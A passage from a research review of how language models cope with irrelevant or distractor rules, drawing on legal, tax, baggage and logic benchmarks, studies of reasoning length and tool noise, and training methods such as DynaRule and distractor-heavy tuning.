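| Model | Tax amounts, direct | Tax, Prolog | Tax, Prolog with examples | Baggage, direct | Baggage, Prolog | Baggage, Prolog with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
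| o3 | 34% | 44% | 15% | 38% | 19% | 91% |
| GPT-5.1 | 16% | 44% | 33% | 28% | 40% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 28% | 17% | 30% | 3% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41% | 22% | 22% | 6% | 6% | 86% |

(The 95% margins are as wide as 16 points for tax and 12 for baggage.)

Translation into code helped some models with tax and hurt others. On baggage rules, a few worked examples raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 6% to 86%, even though the policy text and its irrelevant provisions stayed the same, so distraction probably didn't cause most of the earlier failures.

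An unstated convention may have caused many of them. Xiao and Cai note that the airline problems don't specify how to allocate baggage charges. If a passenger has one free bag and two bags of different weights, the fee can depend on which bag counts as the free one. The worked examples may have shown the models which bag the benchmark treats as free.

### How the hard tasks were chosen

To find hard tasks, Dou and colleagues had o3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate every task into Prolog twice. They kept tasks with at least one failure, and people then removed the ambiguous ones. This selection puts translation at a disadvantage in any comparison with direct answers. It also disadvantages those three models, which may partly explain why GPT-5.1 often did better than the newer GPT-5.2.

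The hard housing questions come with an average of 588 tokens of law, compared with 2,219 for the full set, so a large amount of irrelevant text can't be what makes them hard. Yet when GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 failed every attempt at a housing question, the mistake in their programs was a wrong rule at least 93% of the time. Wrong rules accounted for 31% to 35% of such failures on tax amounts, where wrong facts about the case were more common, and at most 12% on baggage, where most errors were numerical. RuleBench similarly found that the typical error depends on the task.

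A correct answer doesn't guarantee that a program used the right rules. In one tax case, Alice can claim $4,000, made up of $2,000 for herself and $2,000 for her father. Xiao and Cai found that DeonticBench's reference program gets the same total by counting the father twice and leaving Alice out.

The low tax scores are also weak evidence about tax problems in general. LegalBench, an older collection of legal tests, draws on the same source of tax cases. Its scoring program deleted decimal points, so it read $259,487.13 as almost 26 million dollars. It accepted only 8 or 9 of 96 answers from each of Xiao and Cai's three models. After this fault and a related one with zeros were fixed, it accepted 87 to 91. The models were clearly far better than their original LegalBench scores suggested, although LegalBench allows an error of about 10% on most amounts, while DeonticBench allows only one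 dollar.

### When the law has to be found first

RuleArena and DeonticBench give models the law, but a working assistant usually has to search for it. *AI for Statutory Simplification* (2025) tested this kind of search on US state labour law. The best combination of retriever and model reached an F1 score of only 0.69, and even on yes/no questions, models misread the requirements more than a third of the time. These results don't show whether the errors came from missing provisions or unneeded ones.

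*GPBam* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating them. It tested seven models on 81 cases in the style of the German state law exam, each of which required a complete legal opinion. Three language models graded the opinions out of 100 against reference solutions. The study tested the models with no search, with several kinds of search, and with the statutes that the reference solution cites.

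With 50 results, the best search method found only 24% of the cited provisions, or about 12 of the 52 that the reference solutions cite on average. If each result is a single provision, roughly three quarters of the results were distractors. No search method raised any model's score by more than 4.1 points, and three of the seven models did not improve significantly with any method.

When models were given the cited statutes directly, including 91% of the provisions they needed, their scores rose by only 2 to 6 points, so neither missing nor surplus provisions can explain most of their errors. Among 32 models working without search, those that could recite statutes accurately also wrote much better opinions (a correlation of 0.92). These models may already have known much of the law, or strong models may be better at both tasks. Private rules, such as an unpublished baggage policy, are different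 because a model can't have learned them in training.

Al Zubaer and colleagues also point out that better retrieval did not consistently produce better answers in *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark*. IRCoT's repeated searches on RuleWorld did not consistently improve answers either.

### Financial statements from the wrong year

An outdated tax table can differ from the current one in little more than its year and its amounts. A study by Seekr, an AI company, tests a similar situation with records instead of rules. Sugue (2026), in *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval*, reports that Seekr asked two models 80 questions about US Treasury financial statements:

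| Input | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct statement only | 95.0% | 92.5% |
| Similar statements from other years added | 85.0% | 87.5% |
| Search across all statements | 37.1% | 30.4% |

(The last row counts only the questions that the models answered.)

With the similar statements added, Llama gave eight fewer correct answers and Qwen four fewer. Qwen's drop of four out of 80 could easily be chance. The report mentions no control that added filler text instead, so the longer input may have contributed to both drops. Most of the much larger drop in the last row came from searches that selected the wrong statement. The study is a reasonable parallel for near-miss rules, but it is small and comes from a company with a commercial interest in the subject.

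### Distraction or difficulty?

In OpenExempt, the effect of distraction is hard to separate from the difficulty of the task. Its 9,765 bankruptcy problems include a controlled test of distracting *facts*, such as a debtor's 28-day stay in Arizona for a boating course, or a savings account that belongs to a nephew. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost little or nothing on four of the five tasks when the text included irrelevant facts, opinions or both. On the fifth, which asks for the best way to divide all the exemptions among the debtor's property, every reasoning model did substantially worse. The distracting sentences were identical in all five tasks, so the harm depended on how much other reasoning the task required. This fits the idea from the synthetic tests that distractors do more harm in longer problems, although these distractors aren't rules.

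The effect of irrelevant *laws* is harder to assess. GPT-5's F1 score on the fifth task fell from 0.93 on the basic problems to 0.40 on the advanced ones. The advanced problems include laws from more states, but they also have more property and more changes of address. Increasing only the number of assets, from two to eight, lowered GPT-5's score by 0.03. Servantez and colleagues therefore attribute the larger fall to a combination of difficulties. The irrelevant state laws could be an important part of that combination, but none of the benchmark's tests varies them alone. A test of their effect would keep the debtor and the property the same and add the laws of states where the debtor never lived.

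OpenExempt also tests misleading information by accident. Some of its problems supply the results of earlier steps, including the maximum each exemption can protect. In one problem, a married couple owns a car worth $8,200. Under the benchmark's own notes, each spouse can protect $4,450, or $8,900 together, but the supplied result gives a maximum of $4,450.

Xiao and Cai took 69 such problems, changed the question to a single dollar amount, and stated who owned what and which exemptions applied. Each model then answered with the original figures, with corrected figures and with no figures:

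| Model | Original figures | Corrected figures | No figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 50 of 69 | 68 | 69 |
| GPT6 Luna | 66 | 68 | 69 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 65 | 64 | 69 |

Haiku 5.5 got 18 more problems right with the corrected figures and got no new ones wrong, which chance can't plausibly explain. The changes for the other two models are small enough to be due to chance. All three models solved every problem when they had to work out the amounts themselves, so Haiku 5.5 apparently accepted wrong figures that it could have calculated correctly from the law.

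The faulty figures may also help explain why four of the six reasoning models in the original study became worse at calculating the unprotected total when they received the answers to earlier steps. Servantez and colleagues suggest that the supplied answers disrupted the models' own reasoning, but in some problems the supplied amounts may have been too low.

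## Do longer reasoning and the use of tools help?

Written reasoning usually helps models deal with distractor rules, and in the best test with rules it prevented most of the harm. On some tasks, however, models reach the right answer early but then abandon it because they reason about the distractors, and tools can make this worse. Most of the evidence for this comes from tests with riddles, documents and chat rather than rules, and from models released in 2025.

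### Checking a rule, or finding a use for it

A model that writes out its reasoning can check the conditions of D2, the rule about domestic flights, one at a time, note that Ana is flying abroad, and drop the rule. If the model answers her question immediately, it has to reject D2 while reading it.

The same freedom lets a model find a use for D4, the withdrawn 40-dollar charge. It may derive two free bags from G1 and G2, notice that D4 charges for a second bag, and try to reconcile the two, perhaps by assuming that the free allowance includes hand luggage. It would then wrongly conclude that Ana owes 40 dollars, even though its reasoning looks careful.

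A simple calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose a model considers each of $n$ distractors $k$ times, and each time there is a chance $e$ that it wrongly accepts the rule. If the chances are independent and the model never corrects a mistake, the probability that it accepts at least one distractor is:

$$1-(1-e)^{nk}$$

With 20 distractors, one look at each and $e$ = 1%, the chance of at least one mistake is 18%. Three looks at each raise it to 45%, but if careful reasoning also lowers $e$ to 0.1%, the chance is only 6%. Longer reasoning therefore helps if it reduces $e$ by a larger factor than it increases the number of looks. Real models also correct some of their mistakes, which is another reason longer reasoning can help.

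### The same model with reasoning on and off

*QMFOL* provides the best evidence on whether reasoning helps, because its distractors are rules and it tested two models with reasoning both on and off. Reasoning raised DeepSeek V3.2's accuracy by 5 points without distractors and by 24 points with 20 distractors. For GPT-5.4, the gain grew from 30 points to 42.

The amount of reasoning was a poor predictor of how well a model resisted distractors. GPT-5.4 at high effort wrote about 2,700 tokens per problem and lost 1.7 points with 20 distractors, while Qwen3.5-27B wrote about 15,000 and lost 9.4 points.

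While reasoning, a model can also add a rule that isn't in the problem. In one problem with no distractor rules, the premises stated that every natural number is a multiple of 2, and the model had to judge whether no natural number is a Mersenne number. The correct answer was "Unknown", because the premises didn't connect the two. DeepSeek V3.2 recalled that Mersenne numbers are odd and answered "True".

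Training a model to reason also does not guarantee an advantage over models that answer directly. In the test by Islam and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 14B had far more trouble with unrelated rules than the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B did.

The results are less favourable for distracting instructions. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) tested whether models ignore instructions that appear inside reference text. Switching on reasoning consistently lowered the scores of Qwen3 models with up to about 32 billion parameters, but larger models showed a different trend. Reasoning may have helped less here because an instruction such as "translate this paragraph" has no conditions to compare with the facts of a case.

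### An apple and an orange

The main evidence against longer reasoning comes from *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* by Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025). They built tasks on which models do worse the longer they reason, and tested nine reasoning models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Qwen and DeepSeek.

In the simplest task, the model has to work out how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, and a friend's riddle gives a 61% probability that they are a Red Delicious apple and a navel orange. The riddle is a distractor, and adding more like it doesn't change the answer, which is 2. The test had 2,500 of these questions, with one to five distractors each, and another 2,500 with snippets of Python code as distractors.

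Gema and colleagues varied the length of the reasoning in two ways. In the *controlled* set-up, they gave the models instructions ranging from "don't think" to "ultrathink", along with a token budget for most models. In the *natural* set-up, they had each model answer every question five times, ranked the five answers by length, and compared the accuracy of the shortest and longest answers.

Claude Opus 4 was almost perfect on the riddles with little or no reasoning, but fell to 85–90% with long reasoning. With Python snippets it fell to about 80%. DeepSeek R1 had the steepest drop, from 70% to 30% on riddles with five distractors, but only in the natural set-up. OpenAI's o3 was fairly stable on the riddles. On the Python version it improved when it had to reason for longer, though from a lower starting point.

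According to Gema and colleagues, the models' written reasoning often began with the distractors, turned to the simple answer, and then returned to the distractors. The models also tried to use all the information in the prompt. Since a question about two pieces of fruit requires no searching, this supports the idea that models tend to treat everything they are given as meant to be used.

Distractors can even help in one variant of the task. Its questions used wording from famous puzzles, such as the Birthday Paradox, but asked something trivial, such as how many rooms a sentence beginning "In a room" describes. Models recognised the puzzle and applied its complicated solution. Adding more distractors tended to raise accuracy in the controlled set-up, especially for o3, probably because they made the puzzle harder to recognise.

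Longer reasoning did not cause this damage on GSM-IC, the older test that adds an irrelevant sentence to school maths problems. So an irrelevant sentence alone isn't enough to make longer reasoning harmful.

### Does the length cause the errors?

In the natural set-up, mistakes could cause longer reasoning, rather than the reverse. A model that has made a mistake may write more because it is stuck. Comparing five answers to the same question removes differences in difficulty between questions, but it doesn't rule this out.

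The controlled set-up is better evidence because the experimenters choose how much reasoning to ask for. Claude Opus 4 got worse there too, so longer reasoning does seem to have hurt it. The largest fall, DeepSeek R1's from 70% to 30%, did not appear in that set-up, so it is the least well supported result.

The same difficulty appears in Zebra Puzzles, the task closest to reasoning with rules. A model receives clues about a group of people and has to work out, say, which position the designer occupies. Each clue rules out some arrangements, and the smaller puzzles include distracting clues. In the natural set-up, longer answers were less accurate. In the shortest answers, models worked through the clues systematically, while in the longest they often tested one arrangement after another and doubted deductions they had already made. Results in the controlled set-up were mixed. Claude Opus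 4 first improved, then got worse, and then recovered. o3 clearly improved only on the largest puzzles, which have no distracting clues, so either their size or the lack of distractors could explain the improvement.

Gema and colleagues also asked models to predict students' grades from their habits. When it reasoned for longer, Claude Opus 4 gave less weight to study time, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress. Giving it 8 or 16 examples of students with their grades largely corrected this. Distractors may therefore do the most harm when nothing in the input indicates what matters.

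In tests that don't measure distraction, longer reasoning often makes little difference. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 models on factual questions. At higher reasoning effort, o4-mini produced more than eight times as many reasoning tokens, but its accuracy hardly changed.

Distractors can also make reasoning too short. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that reasoning models write significantly fewer reasoning tokens for a problem with irrelevant context than for the same problem alone. A model that reads a hundred rules might then check fewer of their conditions, even though there are more to check.

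A direct test with rules would give one model the same *QMFOL* problems at low, medium and high effort, with and without distractors. *QMFOL* only compares reasoning switched on with reasoning switched off. Nobody seems to have run such a test, or repeated the fruit experiment, on models released since mid-2026.

### NoisyBench

*Lost in the Noise*, from January 2026, describes a much broader test called NoisyBench. It has 2,766 questions from 11 existing datasets:

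- **Answering from documents:** SealQA, MultihopRAG and MuSiQue.
- **Reasoning:** BBEH-Mini (logic), AIME25 (competition maths) and GPQA-Diamond (science).
- **Alignment:** two sets of questions about a model's self-awareness and survival instinct, and BBQ, a test of social bias.
- **Tool use:** the retail and airline parts of TauBench, which simulates customer service.

Seven reasoning models answered questions under four conditions: no distractors, up to 100 random documents, up to 20 random chat histories, and hard negatives, which are distractors that closely resemble useful material. The document datasets already had hard negatives, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote them for the other tasks.

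NoisyBench's distractors are mostly documents and chat, not rules. The researchers tested only reasoning models, so the results can't show whether these are easier or harder to distract than models that answer without reasoning.

Input length may explain part of the damage, since most distractors were longer than 12,000 tokens and no condition used neutral filler. But content also mattered. When the researchers kept the total length constant in a separate experiment, mixtures of different kinds of distractor did more harm than any single kind, and mixtures with hard negatives did the most.

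Losses varied greatly between datasets. With hard negatives, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost fewer than 5 points on AIME25, but its score on BBEH-Mini fell from 70.2% to 35.2%. On MultihopRAG it lost 51 points, while gpt-oss-120b lost fewer than 5.

### The 80.6% drop

The paper's headline is a performance drop of up to 80%, which comes from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Its average fell from 32.4 to 6.3 with hard negatives, or by 80.6%. But this average is a harmonic mean. For $n$ scores $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the harmonic mean is:

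$$H=\frac{n}{\dfrac{1}{x_1}+\dots+\dfrac{1}{x_n}}$$

A very low score has a large reciprocal, so it can make up most of the sum of reciprocals. With hard negatives, the model scored 0.8 on the retail tasks. The reciprocal of that score is 1.25, more than twice the total for the other ten scores, whose reciprocals add up to 0.49.

If the model had scored 1.6 on the retail tasks instead of 0.8, the headline drop would have been 70%. If it had scored zero, the drop would have been 100%, regardless of its scores on the other ten datasets. Without the retail tasks, the drop is 51%.

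With an ordinary mean, the same model falls from 48.5 to 26.8, a drop of about 45%. The other models' drops also shrink:

| Model | Harmonic mean, clean to hard negatives | Drop | Ordinary mean, clean to hard negatives | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 to 48.0 | 38% | 80.2 to 57.0 | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.6 to 45.6 | 35% | 73.3 to 54.2 | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 to 47.6 | 34% | 75.8 to 57.1 | 25% |
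| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 to 50.2 | 30% | 75.4 to 59.8 | 21% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 58.8 to 35.0 | 40% | 63.5 to 40.5 | 36% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 58.4 to 32.7 | 44% | 62.7 to 40.3 | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 to 6.3 | 81% | 48.5 to 26.8 | 45% |

A harmonic mean is reasonable if one serious weakness makes a model unusable, but it is a poor measure of typical harm, especially for a model that scored only 10.2 on the retail tasks without distractors. The paper reports that random, unrelated documents lowered the same model's harmonic mean by 64%, but its ordinary mean fell by only 25%. The losses are still large, and by either mean, hard negatives did the most harm to all seven models.

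The individual scores are also hard to interpret. For most datasets, NoisyBench reports pass@k, which counts a question as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts is right, and it uses $k = 8$ where the original benchmark doesn't specify a value. With eight attempts, random guessing on four-option questions would score about 90%, which is higher than any model scored on GPQA-Diamond. Either the models repeated the same mistakes in all eight attempts or $k$ was lower for that dataset.

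### Customer service under a written policy

TauBench is the part of NoisyBench closest to reasoning with rules. The model acts as a customer-service agent that must follow a company's policy while it talks to a simulated customer and looks up or changes orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores were:

| Condition | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 74.8 | 52.0 |
| Random documents | 70.4 | 40.0 |
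| Random chat | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Hard negatives | 25.2 | 44.0 |

With hard negatives, the retail score fell by two thirds. The airline score fell by only 8 points, which is less than it fell with random text. Both scores use pass^k, which requires all $k$ attempts to succeed. If $k$ were 4, a fall in the single-attempt success rate from 93% to 71% would be enough to produce the retail result.

It also isn't clear that the distractors misled the agent. In a printed airline example, a customer wants to fly from New York to Seattle with three bags. The distractor adds that the customer remembers an offer of a free first bag on domestic flights but isn't sure whether it applies. This text is written to the customer as "you" and appears with the instructions for playing the customer. If only the simulated customer received it, the customer's confusion may have caused some of the failures.

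The offer also isn't clearly irrelevant, since the flight is domestic and the customer has bags to check. A cleaner test would leave the customer unchanged and add unnecessary rules to the company's policy.

### What the distractors did to the reasoning

The researchers also measured how similar each distractor was to its question and sorted the pairs into five groups by similarity. As similarity rose, accuracy fell and the reasoning got longer. Longer distractors did not lead to longer outputs, so the models weren't simply writing more because they had more to read. But the most similar distractors are likely to be hard negatives and the least similar ones random text, so the groups may differ in ways other than similarity.

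This seems to conflict with *Reasoning Shift*, where irrelevant context shortened the reasoning. Both results could be right if models spend little reasoning on text that is obviously unrelated but more on text that looks useful. D2 would then lengthen the reasoning about Ana's bags, but the meal-voucher rule would not.

In another experiment, the researchers added between zero and ten hard negatives and measured the models' uncertainty about each next token. Uncertainty rose steadily as they added more. However, they averaged only the ten most uncertain tokens in each answer. This average tends to rise with length because a longer answer has more tokens, even if the model is no less certain about a typical one.

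The third analysis used the fruit riddles from Gema and colleagues. Qwen3-4B-Thinking's attention to the distractor was much higher when it got a riddle wrong than when it got one right. This is a correlation, so the attention may have caused the mistakes, or the model may have attended more to the riddle's percentages because it was already using them to reach an answer. Reducing the attention to the distractor and checking whether the answers improve would help to distinguish these explanations.

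Finally, the researchers repeated the natural set-up, ranking five answers to each question by length. Without distractors, longer answers were less accurate on BBQ and BBEH-Mini but more accurate on MuSiQue and the retail tasks. With hard negatives, longer answers were less accurate on every benchmark tested, even MuSiQue and the retail tasks. This version has the same weakness as the original, because a confused model may write more.

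### Why tools helped only with clean inputs

NoisyBench also compared reasoning models with agents built from them that could use tools such as a retriever and a calculator. The agents did better than the plain models on clean inputs but worse in all three noisy conditions.

Tools help on clean inputs because a retriever can supply missing facts and a calculator avoids arithmetic mistakes. The paper gives three reasons why this benefit reverses when the input contains distractors. Agents treat tool output as reliable, they carry early mistakes into later steps, and once distracted, they make misguided tool calls that bring in more irrelevant text.

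All three could happen with Ana's bags. If an agent makes a mistake about D2 and so searches for the price of a second bag, it will find D4, which seems to confirm that a fee is due.

The experiment doesn't show how much each reason contributes. *Are Tools All We Need?* (2026) is better suited to measuring that. It poses the same question under seven conditions that change the prompt style, the procedure for calling tools, or the tools' output. One condition supplies correct calculations, another supplies the right evidence, and a third allows only one turn.

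Reasoning can still help an agent when its tools are unreliable. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on customer service, everyday tasks and search. Adding noise to either the user's messages or the tools' output lowered accuracy by 20.8% on average. Among the types of tool noise, failed calls did the most harm, while redundant information did relatively little. Noise in the middle of a task did more harm than noise at the start or end.

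Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability and robustness are not closely related. They also describe reasoning models that treated noise as a meaningful signal and built elaborate arguments around it, much like the invented point about hand luggage. But their conclusion compares a group of reasoning models with a group of others, and the groups contain different models. Comparing the same models with reasoning off and on gives a more favourable picture. These are success rates on τ²-bench, a successor to TauBench:

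| Model | Off, clean | Off, tool noise | On, clean | On, tool noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% | 48% | 73% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 41% | 69% | 46% |
| GLM-4.6 | 74% | 48% | 75% | 56% |
| GLM-4.5 | 62% | 42% | 70% | 49% |
| Qwen3-Max | 57% | 34% | 87% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56% | 31% | 58% | 31% |

Reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by 2 points with clean tools and by 9 with noisy ones. Five of the six models did better under tool noise with reasoning on, and the sixth, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored the same with or without it. The test used only a quarter of the benchmark's tasks, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

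On the search tasks, reasoning didn't consistently help under noise. GLM-4.6 scored 39% without reasoning and 36% with it, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 29% either way. This may be because a model can't always check a search result against other information in its input. It can reject D2 by comparing the rule with Ana's flight, but without the withdrawal notice, nothing in its input shows that D4 no longer applies.

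## What makes a model better at ignoring distractor rules?

The largest measured gains come from training that shows a model which rules each step needs. Training that rewards only the final answer helps some models a lot and others very little, and better prompts have usually made little difference. Irrelevant rules don't mislead a logic solver, but it applies false rules the same way it applies true ones. Nearly all of this evidence comes from small models, and the test distractors mostly resembled those used in training.

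### Filing the rules in a hierarchy

One early approach organised the rules so that a model never had to choose among hundreds at once. Zhu, Xue and colleagues (2023) introduced this method, called Hypotheses-to-Theories, in *Large Language Models can Learn Rules*. They had GPT-4 write down rules while it solved practice problems, then kept the rules that came up often enough and usually led to correct answers. GPT-4 used the resulting library to solve new problems.

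One task was addition in base 16, base 11 and base 9. In base 16, E stands for 14, so one of the rules is 5 + E = 13. GPT-4 had trouble finding the right rule in a long list, so Zhu and colleagues filed every rule under three tags: whether there was a carry, the first digit and the second digit. GPT-4 had to write the tags before the rule. This replaced one choice among several hundred rules with three choices, each among at most 16 options.

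| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No library | 57.4% |
| Library, unsorted | 67.2% |
| Library, sorted | 72.5% |
| Library, sorted and filed under three tags | 78.4% |

The 11-point difference between the unsorted and the tagged library is too large to be due to chance with 300 test problems. Sorting alone accounts for nearly half of the difference.

Addition suits this method unusually well because the digits identify exactly which rule to use. An airline could tag G2 "international, priority members, bags", and a model that followed those tags would skip D2, the similar rule for domestic flights. But the airline would probably file the January-sale rule, which can take away Ana's free bags, under "tickets", so the model would miss it.

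The method also needs someone to design the hierarchy, and the whole library has to fit in the input. The tests used at most about 500 rules.

A hierarchy doesn't protect against false rules either. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the rules' conclusions with random ones, accuracy on the sums fell to 23.7%, below GPT-4's 57.4% with no library. On family relations, it fell from 50.6% to 9.9%.

### Matching fields instead of wording

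*RIMRULE* gives each rule a second, symbolic form with five fields: the topic, the situation, the action to take, how binding the rule is, and the type of tool it concerns. Each field allows only values from a fixed list. A language model translates the user's query into the same fields, and the search compares fields instead of sentences.

This raised a small Llama model's accuracy from 29.4% to 31.1% on one tool-use test and from 54.1% to 56.6% on another, compared with searching the rules' ordinary wording. These gains are weak evidence that fields help, because they amount to about one more task out of 70 and four more out of 175.

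The system also shrinks the library, which leaves fewer distractors to retrieve. It learns its rules from failed attempts, by comparing each failure with a correct solution, and then deletes or generalises rules to lower this cost:

$$\text{cost}(H)=\alpha\sum_{r\in H}\ell(r)\;-\;k\log\frac{k}{n}\;-\;(n-k)\log\frac{n-k}{n}$$

Here $H$ is the library, $\ell(r)$ is the length of rule $r$, $\alpha$ sets how much length matters, and $k$ is the number of the $n$ recorded failures that the library corrects. Suppose a library corrects 90 of 100 failures but would correct only 85 without one of its rules. With natural logarithms, deleting that rule would raise the sum of the last two terms from 32.5 to 42.3, so it would lower the total only if the rule's length adds more than 9.8.

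The formula assigns the same penalty to correcting 10 failures out of 100 as to correcting 90. *RIMRULE* relies on starting from a library that already works well, so that each deletion that loses corrections raises the penalty. Consolidation cut one library from 72 rules to 67 and the other from 151 to 121, and accuracy rose slightly on both tests.

That is reasonable for rules that are only advice on using tools, but an airline can't delete a binding rule just because it hasn't yet caused a recorded mistake.

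### How DynaRule selects rules again at each step

Fields and tags don't solve the second-hop problem, where the needed rule matches a conclusion the model hasn't reached yet. DynaRule, the method Yu and colleagues propose alongside RuleWorld, addresses this by storing the rules in the model's attention memory rather than in the input as text. The model can then choose from them again as it reasons.

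For every token a language model reads, each layer stores two vectors, a key and a value. To produce the next token, the layer forms a query vector, compares it with all the keys, and takes a weighted average of the values, with more weight on the keys that match best. DynaRule adds one key and one value for each rule. It works like this:

1. **Storing the rules.** An encoder turns the whole rule into a key and its conclusion into a value. Small trained adapters convert both into the form that the model's own layers use.
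2. **Choosing a layer.** Yu and colleagues look for the layer whose attention to the rules is most concentrated. If $\alpha_m$ is the share of attention that goes to rule $m$, they pick the layer with the lowest average entropy, $-\sum_m \alpha_m \log \alpha_m$. In Qwen2.5-7B this was layer 23.
3. **First selection.** The model reads the question, and this layer keeps the rules whose keys match it best.
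4. **Reasoning.** The model writes the first step of its solution.
5. **New selection.** When it needs another rule, the model writes a special search token. Its internal state at that token, which reflects the reasoning so far, becomes a new query. The layer compares this query with every stored rule, and the new selection replaces the old one.

In the duck problem, the first selection can retrieve the rule about believing because the question mentions believing. After the model writes that the duck is in the royal court, the search token can retrieve the rule about what happens there. The rule about believing can then drop out of the memory, so it no longer acts as a distractor.

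The model has to learn both when to search and what to look for. Its training solutions therefore contain a search token before each step after the first, and labels show which rules each step needs. For a gold rule with score $a_i$, the training adds this penalty to the usual loss for predicting text:

$$-\log\frac{e^{a_i/\tau}}{e^{a_i/\tau}+\sum_{j\in N}e^{a_j/\tau}}$$

$N$ contains the candidate rules that the current step doesn't need, and $\tau$ controls how sensitive the penalty is to differences between scores. If a gold rule scores the same as 99 others, the penalty is $\log 100 \approx 4.6$. The penalty approaches zero as the gold rule's score rises further above the others.

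$N$ also includes the gold rules of other steps, so the model is penalised for choosing a rule from the solution too early or too late.

### DynaRule's results

Over all question types, with the rules both in English and as formulas, DynaRule averaged 84.8% with 1,000 rules and 57.0% with 10,000. The base model was Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 30.3% when it had 1,000 rules in its input. The table compares DynaRule with SR-KI, an earlier method that also keeps rules in the attention memory but is trained to select them only once. The rules here are in English:

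| Question type | SR-KI, 1,000 rules | DynaRule, 1,000 rules | SR-KI, 10,000 rules | DynaRule, 10,000 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rule | 98% | 98% | 74% | 80% |
| Parallel, 2 to 4 gold rules | 88% | 98% | 51% | 86% |
| Parallel, 5 to 8 gold rules | 83% | 96% | 41% | 73% |
| Two hops | 58% | 84% | 12% | 60% |
| Three hops | 14% | 64% | 8% | 16% |
| Four hops | 4% | 68% | 4% | 24% |

With 1,000 rules, DynaRule gained 64 points on four-hop chains but nothing on single-rule questions, as we would expect if selecting rules again at each step helps. The model also relied on the stored rules. When Yu and colleagues removed the gold rules from a pool of 100, accuracy fell sharply, often to zero.

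Long chains still usually failed when the pool grew to 10,000 rules. Four-hop accuracy was 24% in English and 14% with formulas. Averaged over all question types and steps, DynaRule ranked about 90% of the English gold rules first. At that rate, a chain needing five rules would get all of them 59% of the time. Accuracy was lower than this, so the search did worse on chains than on average, the model misapplied rules it had found, or both. Yu and colleagues report that recall falls at later steps, where an earlier mistake can misdirect the search.

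DynaRule also did better on chains than much larger models that had the 1,000 rules in their input. It averaged 72% in English and 71% with formulas, compared with 64% and 51% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The comparison favours DynaRule, though, because it learned RuleWorld's unstated conventions in training, and Claude had to guess them.

With a pool of 10,000 rules, DynaRule scored 50.2% on rules it had not seen in training, about 7 points below its usual score. So it had learned more than a particular set of rules. But the new rules came from the same program as the training rules and had the same sentence patterns.

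A baggage policy would be a different test, because near-identical rules such as G2 and D2 would each have to fit into a single key. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this compression loses information. Their pool also contains no conflicting rules, so the results don't show whether DynaRule would choose G2 over the withdrawn charge in D4.

### Training on synthetic rules

Sun and colleagues left the selection to the model and trained it to pick the right rule from its input. Their method, Inferential Rule-Following Tuning (IRFT), shows the model a question $q$, its gold rule $r$ and $n$ randomly chosen noise rules, and trains it to produce the answer $a$. The training minimises the average of:

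$$-\log p(a \mid q, r, r_1, \dots, r_n)$$

All the training problems were artificial tasks about strings of characters. Sun and colleagues then tested Llama-2-7B on RuleBench with two noise rules per question:

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Family relations | 40.4% | 42.9% |
| Harmful texts | 88.9% | 91.8% |
| Crimes under Chinese law | 63.3% | 67.4% |

The model had never trained on rules about families, harmful texts or crimes, so the gains suggest that part of the skill carries over between subjects. The gains are small, however, and the 2.6-point rise on 1,048 family stories could be chance. The set of harmful texts is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation for the gain there. In another RuleBench experiment, two noise rules lowered this model's score on family relations by about 40 points, so the training probably recovered only a small part of the loss.

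Training on problems from the same subjects as the test produced larger gains. These gains may be more useful to an airline, but they are weaker evidence that the model has learned to reject distractors in general.

### Training with many distractors

GSM-DC, the arithmetic test built from graphs, gives clearer evidence of how distractors in training can affect a model. Yang and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on 30,000 problems of up to 15 steps, and repeated the training with different numbers of distractors. On two-step problems, for example, "light" meant up to two distractors, "medium" three or four, and "hard" five or more. The levels therefore differ in the number of distractors, not in how closely the distractors resemble the needed quantities.

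These are the step accuracies on test problems that contained distractors, with and without a search method described below:

| Training | Up to 15 steps | Up to 15 steps, with search | 16 to 22 steps | 16 to 22 steps, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distractors | 35.9% | 36.4% | 13.2% | 15.8% |
| Light | 64.8% | 66.1% | 6.9% | 9.6% |
| Medium | 65.8% | 70.1% | 7.2% | 13.5% |
| Hard | 78.0% | 79.5% | 18.6% | 24.2% |
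| Mixed | 73.2% | 75.8% | 15.3% | 19.1% |

Hard training more than doubled accuracy on problems of familiar length. It did not reduce accuracy on problems without distractors, where the model scored 82.3%, compared with 82.0% after training without distractors.

Training on light and medium problems helped models handle distractors on problems of familiar length, but lowered accuracy on longer chains and on problems without distractors. Yang and colleagues conclude that harder distractors make better training material. However, hard problems are also several times longer than light ones, so a model trained on 30,000 hard problems also trained on more text. Training on equal amounts of text would show how much the distractors themselves contributed.

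Distractor training also doesn't teach a model to follow longer chains. In a related comparison, a model trained only on problems with distractors solved 33% of 16-step problems, while one trained without them solved 22%. At 22 steps, both solved about 6%.

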